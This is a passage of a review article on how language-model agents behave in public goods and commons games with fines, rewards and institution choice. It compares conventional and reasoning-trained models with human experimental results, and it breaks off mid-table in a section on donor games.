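# Sanctioning and reward institutions among language-model agents in public goods games

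## Public goods games with fines, rewards and a choice of institution

A public goods game is an economics experiment in which each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by keeping their own money. Economists and political scientists use the game as a simple model of larger problems where individual and group interests conflict, such as climate agreements. In many versions, players can also pay to fine or reward one another, and in a few they choose whether to join a group that allows this. Since 2024, researchers have run these games with language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in place of people. They took most of the rules from the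 human experiments and often compare the models' play with the human results.

### The payoffs

Suppose N players each start a round with an endowment of e tokens, and player i contributes c_i of them. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor α and divides it by N. Player i then earns

π_i = (e − c_i) + αΣc_j/N, with 1 < α < N.

The bracket is what player i keeps, and the rest is an equal share of the pot. If player i contributes one more token, the bracket falls by 1 and the share rises by α/N, the marginal per-capita return. Because α is smaller than N, this return is below 1 and the player loses part of every token contributed. The loss is the same whatever the other players do, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice, meaning the best reply to any behaviour by the others. The group as a whole gains from each contribution, because each token in the pot becomes α tokens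 and α is above 1. A player who contributes little or nothing and still collects a share of the pot is free-riding.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a well-known human experiment to language models, using seven players with 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. Each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it. If all seven give everything, the pot of 140 grows to 224 and each player receives 32. If one player keeps all 20, the pot of 120 grows to 192 and each share is 27.4, so that player ends up with 47.4, about 15.4 more than by contributing. The other six lose about 4.6 each, leaving the group as a whole 12 tokens poorer. If all seven follow the same reasoning and keep their tokens, each ends up with 20.

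### Fines, rewards and who pays for them

The sanctioning stage comes after the players have seen one another's contributions. Each player gets a further 20 tokens, to keep or to spend on the others. A token spent as a reward adds 1 to the target's earnings, and a token spent as a fine removes 3. With s for the extra endowment, the second stage earns player i

π′_i = s − (tokens i spends) + (reward tokens i receives) − 3 × (fine tokens i receives),

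and the round's total is π_i + π′_i. A reward only moves a token from one player to another. A fine destroys four, one from the payer and three from the target.

How many fine tokens does it take to make free-riding a bad deal? Six of them remove 18, which outweighs the gain of 15.4. Five remove 15 and fall just short. The six contributors can therefore do the job with one token each, out of the 20 that each has available. Round totals, with the extra 20 tokens included, come out like this:

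| Situation | Player who keeps all 20 | Contributor who spends one fine token | Contributor who spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute, no sanctions | – | – | 52.0 |
| One keeps, no fines | 67.4 | – | 47.4 |
| One keeps, five fine tokens | 52.4 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| One keeps, six fine tokens | 49.4 | 46.4 | – |

In the third row, one contributor leaves the fining to the other five and earns a token more than they do. Because that token was not spent on fining, the free-rider still earns slightly more than it would under full cooperation. The contributor is engaging in second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from the cooperation that enforcement brings while leaving others to pay for the enforcement. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) compares the means of enforcement to forests and grazing land, because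 it is also a public good that people can exploit. Ordinary fines do not apply to second-order free-riders, because they did pay into the pot.

A self-interested player can also have a reason to pay for a fine. If the fine works and the free-rider gives 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other six players earns 4.6 more in that round and in every later round in which the free-rider keeps contributing. Someone who bought all six fine tokens alone would recover the cost after two rounds. However, that player would do better if somebody else paid, and a fine in the last round brings no return because there are no later contributions to gain from.

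Rewards can also make giving everything more profitable than keeping everything, but a player needs 16 reward tokens, conditional on contributing, in every round. A fine that everyone expects and therefore avoids costs no one any tokens.

Where players choose between groups, N counts only the members of the chosen group, so the gain from contributing nothing grows with group size. In a pair, each contributed token returns 0.8, and a player gains only 4 by keeping all 20. In a group of twelve, the return drops to 0.13 and the gain rises to 17.3, which six fine tokens are still just enough to offset. Under full cooperation, each member earns 52 in any group of two or more.

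### What people do with fines

Standard economic theory predicts that fines will change nothing in a game with a known last round. A selfish player will not pay to fine anyone in the last round, because there is no later round in which the fine could benefit them. Everyone foresees this, so nobody fears a fine in the last round and nobody contributes. Fining someone in the round before therefore cannot lead to later cooperation, so the same reasoning applies to that round and to each earlier one, back to the first.

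*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested the prediction on 112 students in Zurich and found it badly wrong. The students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 on every contributed token. Each student played ten rounds with fines and ten without, in an order that varied by session. Some groups ("partners") stayed together throughout, while others ("strangers") were reshuffled after every round. The fines used a different scale from the one above. Each point took 10% off the target's earnings from the contribution stage, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

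Strangers contributed 3.7 tokens on average without fines and 11.5 with them. Partners averaged 7.5 without fines and 17.0 with them, and the gap was wider in the last round, at 3.2 and 18.2 tokens. In the last round with fines, 82.5% of partners contributed their whole endowment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without fines. In the sessions where fines came second, contributions jumped in the first round with fines, before anyone had been able to impose one, so the threat alone must have caused part of the increase.

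The students fined a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the average of the rest, up to 6.8 points on average for partners who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others. When partners were fined after giving less than their full endowment, they gave more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Some players also fined people who had contributed more than the average, which researchers now call antisocial punishment. These fines were much lighter, and Fehr and Gächter suggest several possible explanations, including error and revenge on whoever the punisher guessed had fined them earlier.

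In 2002 the same two economists published a stricter version in which no player met another twice, so any benefit from a fine went to people other than the player who imposed it. Contributions again fell without fines and rose with them. Chen and colleagues point out that average income in these experiments was usually lower in the rounds with fines, because fines destroy money. In the 2000 data, however, partner groups earned more with fines than without from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last. Strangers earned more with fines only in the final two rounds.

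### Choosing to live under fines

In Zurich the experimenters decided when fines were available. The early losses give a reason to doubt that people would choose fines themselves. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave players that choice in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, reproduces the experiment with its full methods.

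Eighty-four students in Erfurt played for 30 rounds in seven groups of twelve. At the start of each round, every player chose between a sanctioning institution, whose members could fine and reward one another after contributing, and a sanction-free institution, whose members played the same game without fines or rewards. The endowments, the factor of 1.6 and the prices of fines and rewards were the same as in the worked example. After each round the players saw what everyone in both institutions had contributed and earned, but in a shuffled order, so they could not build reputations or identify and fine contributors who had failed to fine others.

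At first the fines deterred most participants. Only 36.9% chose the sanctioning institution in round one, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, against 44.4 outside. Free-riders inside earned the least, 30.2 tokens, while free-riders outside earned 49.7. The early joiners were a self-selected group who contributed 12.7 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 for the others. About 13% of all participants both contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to fine those who gave little.

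Over the next few rounds, free-riders in the sanction-free institution had fewer contributors to exploit. From round five onward, high contributors in the sanctioning institution earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free one, and players moved to the sanctioning institution. Four in five raised their contribution when they switched, and 27.1% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything at once. By the last round, 92.9% of participants were in the sanctioning institution, contributing an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while contributions in the sanction-free institution had dropped to zero. Over all 30 rounds, contributions averaged 18.3 tokens in the sanctioning institution and 2.9 in the sanction-free one.

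Payoffs explain why participants switched to the institution with fines better than they explain what participants did once there. Newcomers could have contributed, avoided fines and left others to pay for enforcement, which is called second-order free-riding. Yet 62.9% of participants always paid for fines immediately after switching. The gain from second-order free-riding also shrank as free-riders disappeared, because there was less to fine and more people shared the cost. In the last ten rounds, contributors who fined earned less than 2% below those who did not. Throughout the experiment, players used 1.66 fine tokens for each reward token.

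Language-model studies now use these figures as a human yardstick, and they come from 84 people in one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. The result met all their preregistered criteria in five of them. In Oxford only 63.9% of participants finished in the sanctioning institution, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the people outside it. Across the seven laboratories the final share averaged about 85% and reached 96.5% in Zurich, while final contributions inside ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich. So a group of models that ends with 80% of its members in the sanctioning institution, giving 12 tokens each, falls short of the 2006 result and is still within the range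 of what people do. (Lo Iacono and colleagues also list 3.21 tokens, not zero, as the original's last-round contribution in the sanction-free institution. It is low either way.)

### The commons game

In a commons game, players are tempted to take too much from a shared resource, rather than to contribute too little as in a public goods game. The resource regrows unless they overharvest it. Studies of language models repeatedly use one version, GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery scenario, the agents share a lake and each decides how many tons of fish to catch every month. Two other scenarios involve sheep on a common pasture and pollution from factories. Agents alternate between harvesting simultaneously and discussing freely. A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the resource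 collapses.

Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and each month the remaining stock doubles after the catch, up to that limit. Five agents can then take ten tons each every month indefinitely. If one of them takes 20, only 40 tons remain, these grow back to 80, and the sustainable catch falls from ten tons to eight for every agent, including the one that overfished. The public goods game has no such carry-over, because the pot starts empty in every round. Piatti and colleagues stress that even a purely selfish agent in GovSim has to weigh its present catch against its future ones, so restraint there is partly a matter of planning.

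The main result in 2024, now dated, was that the smaller models of the time kept exhausting the resource despite good intentions, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarize it. One suspected cause was poor foresight. To test this, researchers added a sentence to the instructions that gives the agent a threshold and warns that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than that. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reproduces the sentence. Because it both corrects the agent's arithmetic and suggests a fair share, a better outcome could come from either effect.

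GovSim's agents can plead and bargain, but in the original simulation they cannot pay to fine each other. The rules in the language-model studies with sanctions come mostly from the Zurich and Erfurt experiments.

### How a language model plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so researchers turn it into a player by writing a program that runs the game and calls the model for each decision. In the setup of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a round needs up to three calls: one to choose an institution, one to contribute and, in the sanctioning institution, one to assign fines and rewards. Each prompt contains the rules, the payoff formula, the player's total so far, its last five rounds with the reasons it gave, and an anonymised record of what every player did. Each prompt ends with a request for an answer in JSON, a format that software can read, with one field for reasoning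 and another for the decision, such as a number of tokens between 0 and 20. The program extracts the decision, calculates everyone's earnings and includes them in the prompts for the next round.

The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same throughout the game. A person fined in round three may still resent it in round twelve, but the model has only what the current prompt contains, and with a five-round history that fine is gone by round nine. If contributions rise after a fine, it is because the model responds differently to a prompt that mentions one.

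The model's tokens also have no cash value, whereas the students in Erfurt took home 24 euros on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not state what the player should aim for, so the model may treat the game as a contest for the highest personal total, an exercise in teamwork or something else. People bring their own aims to the laboratory too, but the cash at least gives them a common reason to care about the score.

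In many of these studies every player is a copy of the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim, gives a good reason for this: differences in ability could by themselves produce leaders, followers and victims, and confound whatever the experiment is meant to measure. But using one model also reduces the variety among players, and in Erfurt a minority of committed punishers sustained the sanctioning institution through its expensive first rounds. Seven copies of one model start with the same dispositions and come to differ only through their separate histories and the randomness with which a model picks its words. Because of that randomness, researchers repeat each game, commonly five times, and average the results.

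The studies also group their players by how the developers trained them. Conventional models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, start answering immediately, while reasoning-trained models, such as OpenAI's o1, are trained to work through a long chain of thought first. Researchers can adjust how much some of these models reason; o3-mini has low, medium and high settings. The prompts blur the distinction somewhat because they require every player to write out its reasoning before its decision. GPT-4o therefore also writes a few sentences of argument before it gives a number, and o1 writes them in addition to a much longer chain of thought. The models also differ in size, developer and training data, among other things, and any of these differences could explain a gap in contributions between o1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.

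## The view that reasoning training makes models free-ride and avoid enforcement

In early 2025, groups of seven Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average and chose the sanctioning institution 99.6% of the time, while groups of seven o1-mini agents contributed 5.4 tokens and chose it 28% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who ran these games, found that every conventional model they tested contributed more than every reasoning-trained one. They argue that training a model to reason does not by itself make it cooperative, and may make it less so. Li and Shirado (2025) reached much the same conclusion using simpler games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In one experiment, they used the same model throughout and varied only the number of reasoning steps.

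Among models of that period, strong evidence links reasoning to lower contributions. The evidence linking it to less enforcement is less consistent, and some reasoning-trained models fined a lot.

### Seven agents, fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their version of the Erfurt experiment for 15 rounds, while the students had played 30. The program reshuffled the players' labels every round and passed no messages between players, so an agent could neither build a reputation nor make a promise. The students knew the number of rounds in advance, according to the instructions that Gürerk reproduces. The models' prompts give only the number of the current round, so an agent had no known last round to reason backwards from.

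The researchers tested four conventional models, two models from OpenAI's o1 series, and o3-mini at its three reasoning settings. In each round, they classified an agent as a high contributor if it gave at least 15 tokens and as a free-rider if it gave 5 or fewer. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting played only one each because of budget limits. A game with o1-preview cost $55, compared with 28 cents for Llama.

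| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 92.2% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 83.4% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 76.6% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 53.0% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (one game) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
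| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 10.7% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one game) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.8% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 24.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four conventional models made 2,100 contributions, all of more than five tokens, which is very different from how people play. Each conventional model also contributed more on average than any reasoning model, although GPT-4o (13.7) and o3-mini at its high setting (12.6) were close.

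Free-riding in the strict sense was mostly limited to the o1 models. About 69% of o1-mini's contributions were of five tokens or fewer and 24% were of 15 or more, so very few were close to its average of 5.4. At its low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini seldom free-rode and consistently gave around half of its tokens each round. Its contributions also rose with the reasoning setting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the amount of reasoning itself causes free-riding.

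Reasoning and conventional models differ less consistently in how often they join the sanctioning institution. At its medium setting, o3-mini chose that institution every time, more often than Llama, while the conventional GPT-4o-mini chose it in only 59% of cases.

### Whether joining came with free tokens

An agent's choice of institution is good evidence about its attitude to enforcement only if the two institutions are otherwise alike, and the paper is unclear about whether they are. Its description of the rules gives the second 20 tokens, which pay for fines and rewards, to members of the sanctioning institution. If agents outside it received no equivalent, joining would be worth 20 tokens before anyone had contributed or fined. A complete free-rider would still gain by joining unless the other members spent at least seven tokens on fining it. Llama could then have joined nearly every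 time for the extra tokens alone, and o1-mini would have given up tokens by staying out.

The rest of the paper indicates otherwise. A sample of the history shown to agents lists a second-stage payoff of 20 for a member of the sanction-free institution. An o1-preview agent remarked that players who contributed nothing in that institution earned 40 tokens a round, which is possible only with the second 20 included. The reported earnings also show that members of that institution received the second 20. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so o1-mini's average contribution of 5.4 raises average earnings from 20 to about 23.2. If only the 28% of agents in the sanctioning institution had received another 20, the average could not have exceeded 28.8, but it was 39.8.

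So everyone received the second endowment, as in Erfurt, and the agents were choosing between the same game with and without fines and rewards. In the first round, however, agents had no history to look at and could have read the second stage as a bonus for joining, because the prompt says it happens only in the sanctioning institution. From round two, the records showed that agents outside the institution also received 20 tokens.

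### Four patterns of play

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds, which the averages don't show.

They label all four conventional models "increasingly cooperative". The Llama agent whose reasoning they print contributed 10 tokens in round one, 18 in round three and 20 by round six, in a group where every other agent had also chosen the sanctioning institution. It said it started with 10 out of caution, because it did not yet know what the others would do.

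"Increasingly defecting" describes only o1-mini. The agent in the paper's example joined the sanctioning institution in round one, saying that sanctions would encourage others to contribute, so it did not set out to avoid enforcement. It contributed 10 tokens, half of its first endowment, and finished the round with about −10.7. To bring it that low, the other agents must have spent at least eight fine tokens on it, and more if it had not spent all of its second endowment on sanctions. It left the institution immediately, contributed nothing in round two, and in rounds three and six cited the loss as its reason for staying away.

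That sequence changes what "avoiding enforcement" means here. Other copies of o1-mini were evidently willing to pay to fine an agent that had given half its tokens. People in Erfurt also lost money to early fines, but most of them still ended up in the sanctioning institution, whereas few o1-mini agents came back. One possible reason is how the program handles memory. A fine drops out of an agent's history after five rounds, but the history also contains the agent's own stated reasons, so an explanation written in round six that mentions the loss in round one keeps that loss in the history until round eleven.

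The low and medium settings of o3-mini make up the "no change" pattern. One medium-setting agent chose the sanctioning institution in all 15 rounds, gave 10 tokens each time and never fined or rewarded anybody, because everyone else was doing the same and it saw no deviation to respond to. Each member of such a group earns 46 tokens a round when 52 is available. This looks more like following a convention than greed, because the agent repeatedly cites stability and the group's norm. In round one it had said that discouraging free-riders could raise contributions and benefit everyone, but in its printed reasons from later rounds it never considers whether the group could do better by giving more.

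The two configurations that played only one game each, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, were "unstable". One o1-preview agent began in the sanctioning institution and left in round four, reasoning that it could get 40 tokens outside by contributing nothing. It had returned by round nine because it saw that members who contributed everything and rewarded one another earned more, and it earned 66 tokens that round. Rewards only move tokens between members, so anything above 52 came from other agents. In round 14, it noticed that an agent alone in an institution gets its whole contribution back multiplied by 1.6, which would bring its earnings to 52 without cooperation from others. The Erfurt rules prevented this by paying a lone member a flat 40. In round 15, the agent argued for contributing 20 tokens but contributed 10.

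The other unstable model, o3-mini at its high setting, fits the view worst. It contributed the most of any reasoning-trained model but earned the least. With contributions of 12.6 tokens, its agents should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without fines, but they earned 37.0. Only fines destroy tokens in this game, and each fine token destroys four, so each agent must have imposed between two and three fine tokens in an average round. A reluctance to punish therefore does not explain the low earnings. This result comes from a single game, and another might have gone differently.

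### The reasons the agents gave

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written justifications into 15 categories, such as maximising one's payoff, fostering cooperation, avoiding risk, and following a Nash equilibrium (where no player gains by changing only their own choice). A justification could fall into several categories. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and then compared how often each category appeared in the four patterns of play.

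When deciding how much to contribute, increasingly cooperative agents gave a cooperative argument 91.5% of the time, and increasingly defecting agents did so 28.1% of the time. The defecting agents described free-riding as their aim in 28.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the cooperative agents, and appealed to equilibrium reasoning in 35.9%, compared with 3.6%. When choosing an institution, the cooperative agents mentioned gaining some control over the game in 68.5% of their texts, compared with 30.1% for the defecting agents. The defecting agents more often said that they wanted to avoid complications (27.3% compared with 0.4%) or risk (36.7% compared with 5.8%).

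Both kinds of agent said they were trying to earn more, and economic reasons appeared in 94.5% of each group's texts about the choice of institution. But they described different ways of doing it. The Llama agent contributed 20 tokens in round six to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The o1-mini agent observed in round two that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Within a single round, only o1-mini's reasoning is correct, because a token put into a pot shared by seven returns only 0.23 to its owner. Llama's claim could still prove true if other agents respond to a large contribution with rewards or large contributions of their own, and the agent did mention both. But some of its cooperation seems to rest on treating the group's earnings and its own as the same thing.

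The 63-point difference compares o1-mini, the only model in the defecting group, with the four conventional models in the cooperative group, so it is not evidence about o3-mini. It is also unsurprising that agents who give little seldom describe this as cooperation. The texts are the brief justifications in the agents' answers, which need not match whatever led to the decision, as o1-preview's 10 tokens in the last round show. Most of the contrast disappears in the texts about fines and rewards, where defecting agents gave social or cooperative reasons in 82.6% of texts and cooperative agents in 91.2%. When o1-mini did pay to sanction others, it explained its decision in much the same terms as Llama.

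### Changing the rules and the wording

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then checked whether the contrast depended on the details of their game. They reran it with Llama and o1-mini, varying the factor that multiplies the pot, the price and strength of fines, and the size of the endowment, with one run for each change.

Llama's behavior hardly changed across versions. It always contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment and chose the sanctioning institution at least 99% of the time. This held even when a fine token removed only 1 token instead of 3, so the strength of the threat cannot have had much effect on its behavior.

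The o1-mini agents' contributions stayed low but varied more. They gave 31% of their endowment when fines were weak and 17% when each fine token cost three tokens to impose. With a smaller endowment of 10 tokens, they gave half of it and joined the sanctioning institution about half the time; with 40 tokens, they gave 15%. (The reported 51% free-riding rate in the 10-token game is misleading, because the cut-off stayed at five tokens and an agent that gave exactly half counted as a free-rider.) The oddest result was that o1-mini's contributions fell to 1.4 tokens when the factor rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though contributing became cheaper, with each token returning 0.36 instead of 0.23. There was only one game per version, so this may well be chance.

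In the last check, the researchers rewrote the prompts as a story about a community project, with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group in place of the two institutions. The share of o1-mini's contributions that counted as free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, a sizeable change for new wording alone but still far above Llama's 0%. The story also explicitly offered the second endowment only to members of the Accountable group. o1-mini still joined that group in only 28.6% of cases, almost exactly its usual rate, so the apparent bonus of 20 tokens did not make it join more often.

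These runs make it unlikely that the contrast between Llama and o1-mini is an accident of one set of numbers. But they do not cover the other seven configurations, which fall between these two extremes.

### Making one model reason for longer

Llama and o1-mini come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning. Li and Shirado avoided this problem in their first experiment by using GPT-4o throughout. They placed it in a group of four, gave it 100 points and let it contribute either all of them or none. The group's contributions were doubled and split equally, so each contributed point returned half a point to each player. Contributing the 100 points therefore left a player 50 points worse off than keeping them, whatever the others did. The game had no fines, and the prompt described future interaction as uncertain.

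In the basic version, GPT-4o answered without writing out any reasoning, and it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. In the others, it first had to write out a fixed number of reasoning steps, and the researchers asked again whenever it produced too many or too few. The cooperation rate dropped by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15, so nearly all of the fall came with the first five or six steps. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and then of keeping, compared them, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, although nobody had told it that its own interest was the objective.

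Li and Shirado also tried a technique they call reflection. They had GPT-4o answer as usual, then asked it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and answer again. This lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

This is the best evidence in either paper that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation, because the model's weights, size and training data are the same in every condition. But it concerns prompting rather than training, since GPT-4o remained a conventional model following an instruction to list steps. It is also in tension with the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had to write its reasoning before every contribution and never gave five tokens or fewer. A sentence or two of justification may be too little to reduce cooperation. Or the difference may come from the game, which in that study was repeated, allowed any contribution from 0 to 20, and was usually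 played in a group whose members could fine and reward each other.

### Five pairs of models

In their second experiment, Li and Shirado compared conventional and reasoning models from five developers. An early version of the paper has four pairs, and the published version adds Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. Each model played each of six games 100 times, making one decision each time.

Three of the games measure cooperation: the public goods game with 100 points, the dictator game, and the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each either keep 100 points or give them to their partner, who receives double.

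The other three measure willingness to pay for punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest share of a partner's 100 points that it would accept, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given a partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it can pay 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, the model has watched one player take points from another, and it can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the taker.

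Each cell below gives the result without reasoning, then with it. The dictator and ultimatum columns are in points out of 100, and the others count trials out of 100.

| Pair | Dictator: points given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed | Ultimatum: smallest offer accepted | Second-party: punished | Third-party: punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6 / 42.0 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 | 10.0 / 6.8 | 13 / 4 | 98 / 59 |
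| Gemini-2.0-Flash / Flash-Thinking | 47.3 / 29.7 | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 | 9.2 / 7.6 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8 / 27.6 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 10.0 / 21.9 | 90 / 79 | 95 / 100 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41.0 / 32.1 | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 | 20.1 / 22.1 | 92 / 74 | 97 / 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off / on | 50.0 / 9.9 | 100 / 0 | 64 / 0 | 27.5 / 21.2 | 96 / 57 | 100 / 59 |

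Cooperation fell in every model family and in all three cooperation games. Every drop was statistically reliable except DeepSeek's in the prisoner's dilemma, where the conventional model had cooperated in only 3 trials, which left little room for a drop.

All three measures of punishment were lower in the reasoning versions of the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models, though the ultimatum game results barely changed for OpenAI and Google. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less when a partner had let them down, but were more demanding in the ultimatum game and slightly more willing to punish on a third person's behalf. Li and Shirado acknowledge that the effect on punishment may depend on how each developer builds reasoning into its models. The general claim that reasoning makes models avoid enforcement is therefore supported in three of the five model families.

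The size of the effect also varied, most of all between the two pairs that give the closest comparison. For Claude and Qwen, the researchers switched extended thinking on or off in the same model, whereas o1 and GPT-4o are separate products released about seven months apart. With thinking on, Qwen's contributions fell from 64 to none, while those of Claude, Anthropic's model of early 2025, fell only from 99 to 93.

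DeepSeek-V3's results are a reason not to treat conventional models as cooperative by nature. It contributed in 23 of 100 trials here but gave 14.3 of 20 tokens in the other study, where it could contribute only part of its tokens and see how the others had behaved.

### Mixing the two kinds in one group

A free-rider does best among contributors, so o1-mini had little opportunity to profit in groups of seven copies of itself. In their third experiment, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, in every proportion from all GPT-4o to all o1. They ran 100 public goods games of ten rounds each for every combination. The agents learned after each round what the others had done, and they did not know in advance that there would be more rounds.

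If three agents contribute in a round and the fourth keeps its points, each contributor earns 150 points and the fourth agent earns 250. If all four had contributed, each would have earned 200. In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, most clearly in the early rounds.

GPT-4o began by contributing about 95% of the time but contributed less as the rounds went on, with a steeper decline in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more often when grouped with GPT-4o, but cooperation in groups with two agents of each kind still fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

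Every additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. A group could gain at most 4,000 points in ten rounds, because it made 40 decisions and each contribution added 100 points to its total. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, or 98% of the maximum, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740, or 19%. Free-riding gave an o1 agent an advantage only over the others in its group, and it would have gained more by contributing in a group where everyone contributed.

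These agents could not fine each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues allowed fines but never mixed different models in a group. Neither paper therefore tests the case that matters most for enforcement, in which contributors share a group with free-riders and can fine them.

### Why more analysis would lead to less giving

Both papers offer the same basic explanation. If a player counts only its own tokens, step-by-step analysis of a single round leads it to keep everything, which is the dominant choice. The same analysis leads it not to pay for a fine, since most of the benefit goes to others. On this account, conventional models cooperate because they answer from a generous habit.

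Li and Shirado take the idea, and their title, from research on people. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that participants who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate than those who decided slowly. The language models also differed in speed, with GPT-4o answering in 1.85 seconds on average and o1 in 25.89. Li and Shirado point out that later experiments on people have produced mixed results, so the human finding can give their argument only limited support.

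Some later work fits the explanation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 newer models. GPT-5 Nano reasoned its way to the dominant strategy and cooperated in 1.5% of prisoner's dilemma decisions, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5%. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting, and attributes many failures to cooperate to deliberate strategy. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining position. But agents in that setting lost nothing by helping, so the personal loss from contributing in a public goods game cannot explain their failures to cooperate.

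The explanation fits the punishment results less well. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in the public goods game, which is what a self-interested player would do. But in all 100 trials it paid 6 points to punish someone who had harmed a stranger, and it rejected ultimatum offers of a fifth of the money, although accepting would have earned it more. Even o1 punished on a stranger's behalf in 59 trials, which a purely self-interested player would never do. These models seem to calculate their own gain when deciding whether to contribute and to apply some idea of fairness when deciding whether to punish, and neither paper explains why.

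Analysis can also lead models to cooperate. The o1-preview agent that returned to the sanctioning institution did so because it compared earnings and found that contributors were doing better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models tend to respond more strongly than conventional ones to how a partner has played. This favours cooperation when the partner is cooperative.

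Li and Shirado accept that the models could have done the opposite, grabbing the points at first and seeing the value of cooperation after more thought. They suggest that developers train models on human feedback to be helpful and considerate, which would account for the generous first response. They argue that the techniques for reasoning descend partly from programs built to win at poker and similar games, where one player's gain is another's loss, and that developers measure progress on tests that reward beating others. A model trained this way might carry the same outlook into games where everyone can gain. They offer this as a possibility and did not test it. A simpler possibility is that the models analysed only the current round because the prompt described little else. Doing so lost them points in the ten-round games, because the GPT-4o agents gave less and less to partners who held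 back.

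## The view that language-model groups can make enforcement work

Some groups of language models sustain cooperation when sanctions are available, though these groups seldom use them. Most of the experiments also avoid the problem of second-order free-riding, because the researchers order agents to punish, give one agent the job, or have the program collect the penalty without any player paying to enforce it. The evidence that models respond to enforcement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they will volunteer to pay for it.

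In the games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B agents almost always chose the sanctioning institution, but they contributed almost everything even when fines were weak, so their choice doesn't show whether fines work. It is more informative to compare play with and without a sanction in games where cooperation often fails.

### Fines between two players

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reported an early positive result in a donor game, where players deal with one partner at a time and there is no shared pot. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them at random. One member of each pair, the donor, may give up any number of units, and the recipient gets twice that number. No two agents meet twice, but the donor sees how much the recipient gave to its previous partner, and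 how much that partner had given before, up to three steps back.

After the 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again, for ten generations in all. In a second version, the donor could also spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times in each version.

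| Model | Encounters in which the donor fined | Final resources, compared with no fines |
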